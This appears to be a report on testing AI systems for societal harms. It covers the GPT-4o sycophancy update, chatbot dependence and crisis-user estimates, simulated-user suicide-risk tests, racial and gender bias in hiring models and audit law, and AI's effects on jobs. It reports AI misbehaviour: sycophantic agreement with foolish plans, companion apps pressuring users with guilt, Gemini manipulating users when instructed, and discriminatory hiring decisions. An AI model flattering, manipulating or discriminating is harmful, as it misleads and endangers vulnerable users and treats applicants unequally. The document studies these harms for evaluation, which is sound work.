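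The expert testers were OpenAI's own. The company brings in external red-teamers for frontier models and risky new product features, but neither account mentions any for this update. The case therefore shows that a harmful change can reach hundreds of millions of people in an update the company considers too minor for outside testing. It isn't evidence that outside testers overlook sycophancy.

External testers could probably have caught the problem if someone had asked them to look for it. They could have described foolish plans and paranoid theories to the old and new versions and counted how often each agreed. OpenAI had no such test in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

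The testers would have needed access to the product as customers saw it, not only the model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". A system message contains standing instructions that the user doesn't see, and a tester working without it could miss a fault it causes.

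OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy. It promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and the user trials look good. It also planned to have volunteers try some updates and give feedback before release. Volunteers who know they are testing could describe what bothers them, which a thumbs-up cannot convey, but they might still enjoy the flattery.

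### Emotional dependence

A sycophantic answer is visible in a single conversation, but dependence on a chatbot develops over many. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. At the start and the end, participants answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

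On average, people were slightly less lonely after four weeks and spent slightly less time with others. Every group used a chatbot, so these changes could have other causes, such as holidays or the season.

The differences between groups are better evidence. At the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, and the expressive voice did no more harm than the neutral one. Someone judging the designs by how human they seemed would probably have predicted the opposite. The advantages of voice faded among people who used the chatbot longer each day.

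The most worrying result, and the hardest to interpret, is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which makes it less likely that lonely people simply used the chatbot more. But someone whose life got worse during the month might have become lonelier and also turned to the chatbot. To test whether heavy use causes these harms, researchers would have to assign people to it at random, which is hard to justify if they suspect it is harmful.

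The trial also included few people at serious risk. Participants used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged 28. If 0.15% of users show unusually strong attachment to a chatbot in a given week, as OpenAI later estimated, a random sample of 981 people would include one or two of them. A trial of this size can detect a small average change across participants, but it can't detect a severe change that affects so few of them.

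How habit-forming an AI companion appears depends heavily on the comparison group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The trial was small, but its result is a reason not to treat every habit as a sign of harmful dependence.

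Longer studies have other problems. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Only 439 of them, or 37%, answered a second survey about a year later. The study links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being, through less contact with people. However, it is observational, and those who dropped out may have fared differently from those who stayed. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody recorded. The study also could not have been done before the product was released, because it followed people who had already chosen to use it.

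Outsiders can look instead for design features that might encourage dependence. The same review cites an audit of six popular companion apps, which found that five responded to users' goodbyes with emotional pressure such as guilt. In a separate sample of the general public, these tactics significantly increased engagement. An auditor can check for them in an afternoon, before or after release, and so find a likely cause of dependence without waiting for dependence to develop. However, DeepMind's results on fear and guilt show that a tactic that looks harmful may not have the expected effect.

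### Estimating how many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so even tiny percentages mean many people. The table shows these estimates and how often two versions of GPT-5 met OpenAI's own standards in sets of deliberately difficult conversations.

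| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Acceptable responses, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable responses, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts occur in every population, and OpenAI gave no comparison with similar people who don't use a chatbot. Some users also fall into more than one category.

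The estimates are shaky, because software that searches for something rare produces many false alarms. If 70 of 100,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would correctly flag 63 people and wrongly flag about 1,000. A slight change in the false-alarm rate would alter the estimate more than a real change in the number of people in distress. OpenAI warned that its numbers might change materially as its methods improved.

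The earlier GPT-5's score of 27% is more informative about testing. OpenAI obtained it with new automated tests, comparing the updated model with a version that had been available since August. The score doesn't indicate how the model performs in ordinary use, but it shows that the weakness was measurable. Part of this harm had gone unmeasured because OpenAI's standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm but not emotional reliance or other mental health emergencies. In October, the company said it would add these to its standard tests for future releases.

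More than 170 outside clinicians helped OpenAI by writing ideal answers, reviewing its definitions and grading responses. Those who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found that it gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses. But they agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so tests that rely on such judgments can't settle exactly how many responses are bad.

The same month, the Australian Psychological Society reported that the family of an American high school student had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT guided the teenager to take his own life. Lawsuits can reveal conversations that outside testers would never otherwise see, but an allegation alone does not establish what happened.

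OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a model that responds well to a first mention of suicide may respond worse after hours of talk. OpenAI built a set of difficult long conversations from real situations and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in them. Outside testers don't have those conversations, and they can't ethically ask people in crisis to try a chatbot that might respond badly, so several groups have turned to simulated users.

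### Simulated users and real ones

VERA-MH is an open test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, most of whom work at the mental health company Spring Health, describe how it works:

1. A second AI model plays a user and holds a conversation with the chatbot. Clinicians helped to write the characters, who differ in age and background, in how much danger they are in, and in how openly they talk about it.
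2. An AI judge rates the chatbot's side of the conversation, for example on whether it noticed the risk and asked about it.
3. The software combines the ratings of all the conversations into an overall result for the chatbot.

The method is quick and puts nobody in danger, so outsiders could use it on a model before release. Its value depends on whether the judge rates conversations as a clinician would and whether the simulated users behave like real ones.

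Early evidence about the judge was mixed. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians rated a set of simulated conversations on several questions. The judge gave the same rating as a clinician 60% of the time on how validating and collaborative the chatbot was, but only 41% of the time on how well it probed the risk of suicide. Clinicians matched each other only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question, so the judge was not obviously worse than another clinician. But it was more lenient, and a lenient judge makes every chatbot look safer. (The clinicians in OpenAI's study agreed more often, at least partly because they only had to decide whether a response was desirable, while these clinicians chose among four ratings.)

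*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a later check with clinicians, found that the simulated users usually conveyed the level of danger their designers had intended, though clinicians found them repetitive. Their openness about suicide exactly matched the intended level in only a minority of conversations, but most mismatches were by a single step. This matters because a chatbot is more likely to miss a hint than a plain statement. If the simulated users are more explicit than real people, a chatbot could pass the test and still miss someone who is reluctant to talk.

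None of these checks compared the simulated conversations with real ones. DeepMind's manipulation study did, and found a large gap. When Gemini 3 Pro was instructed to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated users contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. Without such instructions, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated users behave differently from real people in conversation. They add that they could give the model more hostile instructions when no real person would read its replies, which may explain some of the gap. The tests with simulated users correctly showed that the model manipulated more often when told to, but the rates were more than twice as high as with real people.

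That is good enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot, or for finding conversations in which it fails and having clinicians review them. Testers with simulated users would have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update if those users had presented it with enough bad ideas. Replayed conversations are more realistic for estimating how often a chatbot fails real people, but a recorded user cannot react to what the new model says. Simulated users can react, and can get through a very long conversation in minutes, but they can't become lonely or lose touch with their friends.

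## Discrimination and unequal performance

Testers can look for discrimination by changing one name in a prompt and comparing the model's two answers. This test needs no volunteers, takes seconds, and is easy to score. But testers may learn little from it about how people fare once a company uses the model, because that also depends on the company's instructions, who applies, and what its staff do with the model's answers.

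### Three kinds of bias

- Biased text portrays groups in stereotyped or demeaning ways. A model might make almost every nurse in its stories a woman.
- Unequal accuracy means that a system makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. A medical chatbot might misunderstand questions more often when people write in a regional dialect.
- Unequal decisions affect what people get, such as a job interview, a loan or a hospital bed.

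Each needs its own test. A model that writes balanced stories about nurses might still reject more women who apply for engineering jobs.

### The paired test

Economists developed the paired test to study human employers. In a study published in 2004, researchers answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, found a gap in callback rates of 1.6 percentage points.

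Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used the same method on 14 language models:

1. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each advertisement they created four pairs of applicants. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.
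3. They told the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one applicant at a time, and asked whether to offer a telephone interview, yes or no.
4. They compared the two answers in each of the 24,024 pairs.

Only pairs with different answers affect the result. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and n the total number of pairs, then

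gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510 / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

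The gap is an average, so it can hide many inconsistent answers. GPT-3.5-turbo's answer changed with the name in 5.8% of pairs. The answer from Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B changed in 15% of pairs, but the gap was only 3 points because most of the changes cancelled out. Some changes may have been reactions to a particular name rather than to race.

Testers can reduce that problem by using many names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a test with 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Testers who show a model two applicants at once also have to vary the order, since a model may favour whichever comes first. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), each altered profile appears first in ten runs and second in another ten.

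Testing a version of the résumé with no name is also useful. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model scored a weak résumé lower with a male or female name than with no name. Comparing only male and female names could have missed this.

### The four-fifths ratio

American regulators usually start with real applicants' outcomes, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the "four-fifths rule", a result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, though this rule of thumb does not settle whether an employer broke the law.

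Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.39 / 0.50 = 0.78, just below the line. To check whether this could be chance, an investigator can calculate

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. Here z is about 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the difference could easily be luck. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, z would be about 4.9, and luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

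The same gap in percentage points can pass or fail the four-fifths rule. If a tool advances 60% of one group and 57% of another, the ratio is 0.95, which passes. If it advances 9% and 6%, the ratio is 0.67, which fails. A three-point gap from a paired test therefore doesn't show by itself whether the tool would attract a regulator's attention.

A paired test shows whether a model treats otherwise identical applications differently. The impact ratio compares groups of real applicants, whose applications differ in other ways, so a low ratio might partly reflect differences in experience. But it can reveal that a tool disadvantages a group even without seeing names, because the tool relies on something that varies between groups, such as postcode.

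### Results from language models

Gao and colleagues found that only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
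| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

A tester who checked only for racial bias would have cleared Claude 3 Haiku, which had the largest gender gap in the study. A tool that favours either group treats equally qualified applicants unequally, so the direction of the bias matters less than it may seem.

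Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them closer to it. That fits OpenAI's models, but the study did not examine training, and only one of its models dates from 2023. They also write that bias depends on how a model is prompted, but they used the same prompt throughout, so their experiment can't show how much a different prompt would change the results.

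### Four million real applications

A much larger study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examined decisions about real people, using records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used software from one company, pymetrics, which recommended applicants based on how they played a set of online games. The software was not a language model and the games did not openly reveal anyone's race, so changing applicants' names would not have tested it for racial discrimination.

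Bommasani and colleagues assessed each position separately, as American guidelines do, and found that the software had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. The results looked acceptable when all positions were combined, with the software recommending 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

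Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose 50 of 100 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants advance for one job, so the Black applicants' rate is 0.6 times the White applicants' rate. For another job, 50 of 100 White applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants advance, a ratio of 1.2. Pooled, 100 of 200 White applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants advance, a ratio of 0.9, which is above the four-fifths threshold (0.8) even though the first job's ratio is well below it.

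According to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026), the researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian people would have advanced if the software had recommended every group at the same rate. The estimate is rough because only 40% of applicants had stated their race. The study did not measure whether the games predicted job performance.

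In an earlier study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues instead studied what happened when people applied for jobs. The two findings are compatible because a model that treats groups equally in its training data may not do so among applicants for a particular job.

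Some harm was visible only in data from several employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. An auditor who examined one employer would see only one of those ten rejections.

### Do bias benchmarks predict realistic behaviour?

Developers often test for biased text with standard sets of short questions. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reviews sets that compare the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a sentence, multiple-choice sets, and sets that ask for free text. Google used BBQ, a multiple-choice set, to test PaLM 2, and Anthropic used it to test its early Claude models.

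Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether such tests agree with more realistic ones. They studied stereotypes about gender and occupation in seven models. In one of the short tests, the models were given sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and had to say whom "he" refers to. The researchers then changed "he" to "she" and measured how much less likely each model was to answer correctly.

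For the realistic tests, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English, each about someone in one of 40 occupations. The stereotype score was the share of texts that matched the stereotype minus the share that went against it. If the nurse was a woman in 24 of 30 stories and a man in 6, the score for nurses would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

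The short tests were no help in choosing the least biased model. Among three sizes of Meta's Llama-2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests. Lum and colleagues also compared the models on the three realistic writing tasks, using three measures for each, and the middle model was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons. Picking a model at random would be right in three of the nine, on average. The results for Google's Flan-PaLM models were similar.

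The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so replacing the short questions with bedtime stories would not solve the problem. A model's score on stories is little help in predicting bias in its language exercises, and probably even less help in predicting bias in its hiring decisions. The models are now old, and the study covered only one kind of stereotype, so current benchmarks might do better. But several earlier studies of other models also found that abstract measures of bias were of little use for predicting bias in practical tasks. This is another case of the construct validity problem, so a developer that reports a better benchmark score has shown an improvement only on that benchmark and needs separate evidence for each important use.

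### From the model's answer to the hiring decision

Testing a model before release can't cover every way employers will use it. One employer may ask the model to check for a required licence, and another may ask who would "fit our culture", which leaves much more room for bias. Employers also set different cut-offs. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but 14% of men and only 6% of women score high enough for an employer that interviews the top tenth. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 1 at the median and 0.43 at the employer's cut-off.

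Recruiters can reduce or increase the disparity in a hiring tool's recommendations. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.8. If recruiters interview everyone it recommends and a quarter of the rest in each group, the interview rates are 62.5% and 55%, and the ratio rises to 0.88. If they instead interview 60% of the recommended White applicants, 50% of the recommended Black applicants and no one else, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio falls to 0.67.

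Recruiters are more likely to look beyond the software's recommendations when they have fewer applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time when there were fewer applications. Positions in the pymetrics data attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read, so the software's rejection was usually final.

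To measure the combined effect, researchers have to follow applicants through the whole process, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) does at a public employment agency. They can do this only once an employer is using the tool. Before release, outsiders can at least try a range of plausible prompts, cut-offs and applicant pools to see how much each one changes the result.

### New York City's audit law

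New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, requires audits of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, must publish a summary of the results, and must tell applicants that it uses the tool. The audit reports impact ratios by race and sex. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool.

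Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audits and notices to applicants as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", because outsiders can't distinguish exempt employers from those breaking the law.

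Only 9 of the 386 published ratios fell below 0.8. Employers may have held back bad results, since a poor ratio could help someone sue them, while the penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later analysed all 116 audits they could find and reported that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are more consistent than they appear, because the reports Wright and colleagues collected contained about 30 ratios each. If low ratios were scattered among them at random, about half the reports would contain at least one.

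Many of the audits were poor evidence of whether the tools discriminated. Some used invented applicants, which the law allows when real data are scarce, and at least one scored them with a random number generator. Employers could also pool their data with other companies', so an audit might include few or none of an employer's own applicants. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing.

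Missing demographic data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and 20 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45/120 and the ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this worst case for the published audits and found that 70% of the true ratios could be below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

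*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's rules on AI hiring tools leave it largely to auditors to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. This made it especially important for the city to check the auditors' work, but it did little checking. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 companies' published audits, in which city officials had found only one. The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

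All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could show how many employers had failed to publish a required one. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to search proactively for violations. Their firm sells these audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The department has since gained money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the early priorities of the department's new commissioner.

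The law's scope is also a problem, which more inspectors would not fix. The law leaves out age and disability, and it puts the duty on employers, who often can't see how the software they rent works. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes the law as "scoped too narrowly to meaningfully change employer behavior". The evidence supports that judgement, though too few audits have been published to measure whether discrimination rose or fell.

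### An outside audit that changed products

Independent testers have had more success with face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested these versions and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found that their error rates for the same group were 31.4% and 22.5%. The comparison suggests that the publicity, and not just general progress in the technology, led the three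 companies to improve.

The conditions were unusually favourable for external testing. Anyone could buy access to the products, each photograph had an agreed correct answer, and the researchers could name the companies without their permission. But the second audit used the same photographs as the first, so it doesn't show how much the products improved on other kinds of pictures.

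## Effects on work, knowledge and public life

A fall in the hiring of graduates is a diffuse societal effect, meaning a change in society produced by many uses of many systems. No single output causes it, so nobody can count the failures the way auditors of face analysis could count the photographs each product got wrong. A red-teamer would find nothing to report in a chatbot's sound legal memo, even if a million such memos lead law firms to take on fewer juniors.

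### Why no test has a societal effect as its result

To measure a model's effect on a society, researchers would need an otherwise identical society without the model. Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is a possible substitute, but Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, call the launch a "faulty natural experiment". They used American unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations, meaning those in which language models could affect a large share of the tasks. That risk began to rise in early 2022, months before the launch, and interest rates began to rise eight months before it. When the researchers ignored interest rates, AI exposure appeared to have a large effect after the launch. When they allowed for exposed occupations reacting differently to interest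 rates, the effect was no longer significant.

Even a clean comparison would not show which model caused an effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a 28-month study of 802 developers at one software company. The developers used two AI coding tools, three major new models came out during the study, and the company's records did not show which model anyone was using. If researchers can't separate the models' effects inside a single company, they have little chance of doing so for a country. Holding back one model might also change very little, because its users could switch to a rival.

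People and firms also adapt to a model in ways that a test of the model can't reproduce. In June 2025 one company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before accepting. As the number of requests grew, the load on each reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company's measure, the number of pull requests, did not capture this change in who was checking the code.

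The effects also took time to appear. The company gave its developers unlimited access to the tools but didn't come close to its target until the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing as they gained experience. A trial lasting a few weeks would probably have found a gain of about 12%.

Finally, people disagree about what counts as harm. Some engineers would call the change in code review a loss of human oversight, while others would call it a saving because the share of code changes later undone did not rise. The disagreement over jobs is similar. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, wants governments to maintain full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Someone who thought cash was adequate compensation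 would tolerate more job losses than Sperling.

### From test scores to finished software

The link between a model's measured ability and its effect on society is best documented for work, particularly among software developers. AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on a software engineering test in 2023 and 71.7% a year later. Controlled experiments with people showed smaller and less consistent effects. Developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, but AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower in a field study.

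*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured what happened further along, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tool: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

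| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. New apps became more common on most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

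The researchers explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code and decide what to release, and more code is a poor substitute for that work. A simplified version of their model has one stage, at which code X and human effort H contribute equally to the finished output Y:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated. (At an elasticity of zero, extra code could not replace human effort at all.) If X and H both start at 1 and AI multiplies the code by 2.8, output rises by 24%. If AI produced unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%. On these assumptions, testing whether a new model writes code even faster would tell us almost nothing about how much more software people will get. A model that could also review code would raise the limit, so the bottleneck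 may not last.

### From software to jobs

Most managers had noticed little effect of AI on their firms' results by early 2026. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About seven in ten firms used AI, but more than 90% of the executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee. In a survey of 734 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found a gap between expected and measured gains, which they think probably reflects a delay before better work brings in revenue.

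Some of the gain may never appear in such figures. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the study could rule out an average effect of more than 2% on either. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. A worker who drafts letters faster and spends the extra time checking them does the job differently without any change in the pay record.

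Hiring data show a stronger signal, but only for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. It came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

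The pattern is similar for recent graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren, rated college subjects by how exposed their graduates' usual jobs were to AI. For graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

Researchers still dispute whether AI caused these changes. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. If chatbots were directly replacing junior workers, those firms should have cut back more than others. Frank and colleagues found that graduates from 2021 onward were already entering jobs exposed to AI at lower rates before ChatGPT existed.

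Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not causal, and acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they allow for workers' education. But they also found that it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. The studies that found no effect of AI use older or incomplete data. The Danish records and the American graduates' career histories end in December 2024, and unemployment insurance records miss people who have never had a job. AI therefore does not explain well how the decline began, but it could plausibly have contributed to its recent growth.

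The signal is even weaker in total employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. In a November 2026 report described by Irwin and Brown, researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. They concluded that the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

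The estimate compares the actual 31.9 million white-collar jobs with the roughly 33.4 million projected by extending a trend line. The entire gap would disappear if something unrelated to AI had made white-collar employment grow about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The report's subtitle, listed by the Burning Glass Institute as "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", presents AI as the cause without that caution.

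### Whether AI makes people's ideas more alike

Experiments on writing give a clearer result than the studies of employment, but on a much smaller scale than a society. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with the option of getting plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to each other than the stories people wrote unaided. A tester who judged the stories one by one would have seen the improvement and missed the loss of variety.

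Whether AI assistance makes people's writing more alike can depend on the model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike, while GPT-3 did not. The similarity came from the text InstructGPT contributed, since the parts people wrote themselves remained as varied as before. Testers could compare an unreleased model with its predecessor in the same way, and would need only volunteers and a few days.

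Such a comparison still wouldn't show how uniform a country's writing will become. Everyone in an experiment has the same assignment, and everyone in a group uses the same model. Suppose 30% of texts in real life are written with AI, and two texts become more alike only if the same model helped with both. With a single popular model, 9% of all pairs of texts (0.3²) would become more alike. With three equally popular models that have different habits, 3% would (3 × 0.1²). If people start to imitate the AI-assisted writing they read, the effect could spread well beyond those pairs. The experiments don't measure any of these quantities, just as experiments on persuasion don't measure how many voters will have a persuasive conversation.

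Data from real markets have the opposite weakness, because they cover everyone but don't isolate the effect on variety. Demirer and colleagues cite research finding that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. More books could mean a wider range of ideas or many more versions of the same few. Readers would also disagree about when similarity is harmful. Few people want varied instructions for using a fire extinguisher, but many would regret less variety in novels.

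### What researchers can measure, and when

Researchers can detect parts of a diffuse effect in several ways, mostly after release. The table's delays for payroll and government records are measured from the last data to publication in the studies by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and by Humlum and Vestergaard.

| Method | What it can detect | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Field test with ordinary users | How people respond to a product during set tasks | Possible before release |
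| Staged release | Differences between people with and without access | Weeks or months after the first users get access |
| Analysis of real conversations | What people use a model for | Days to months after use |
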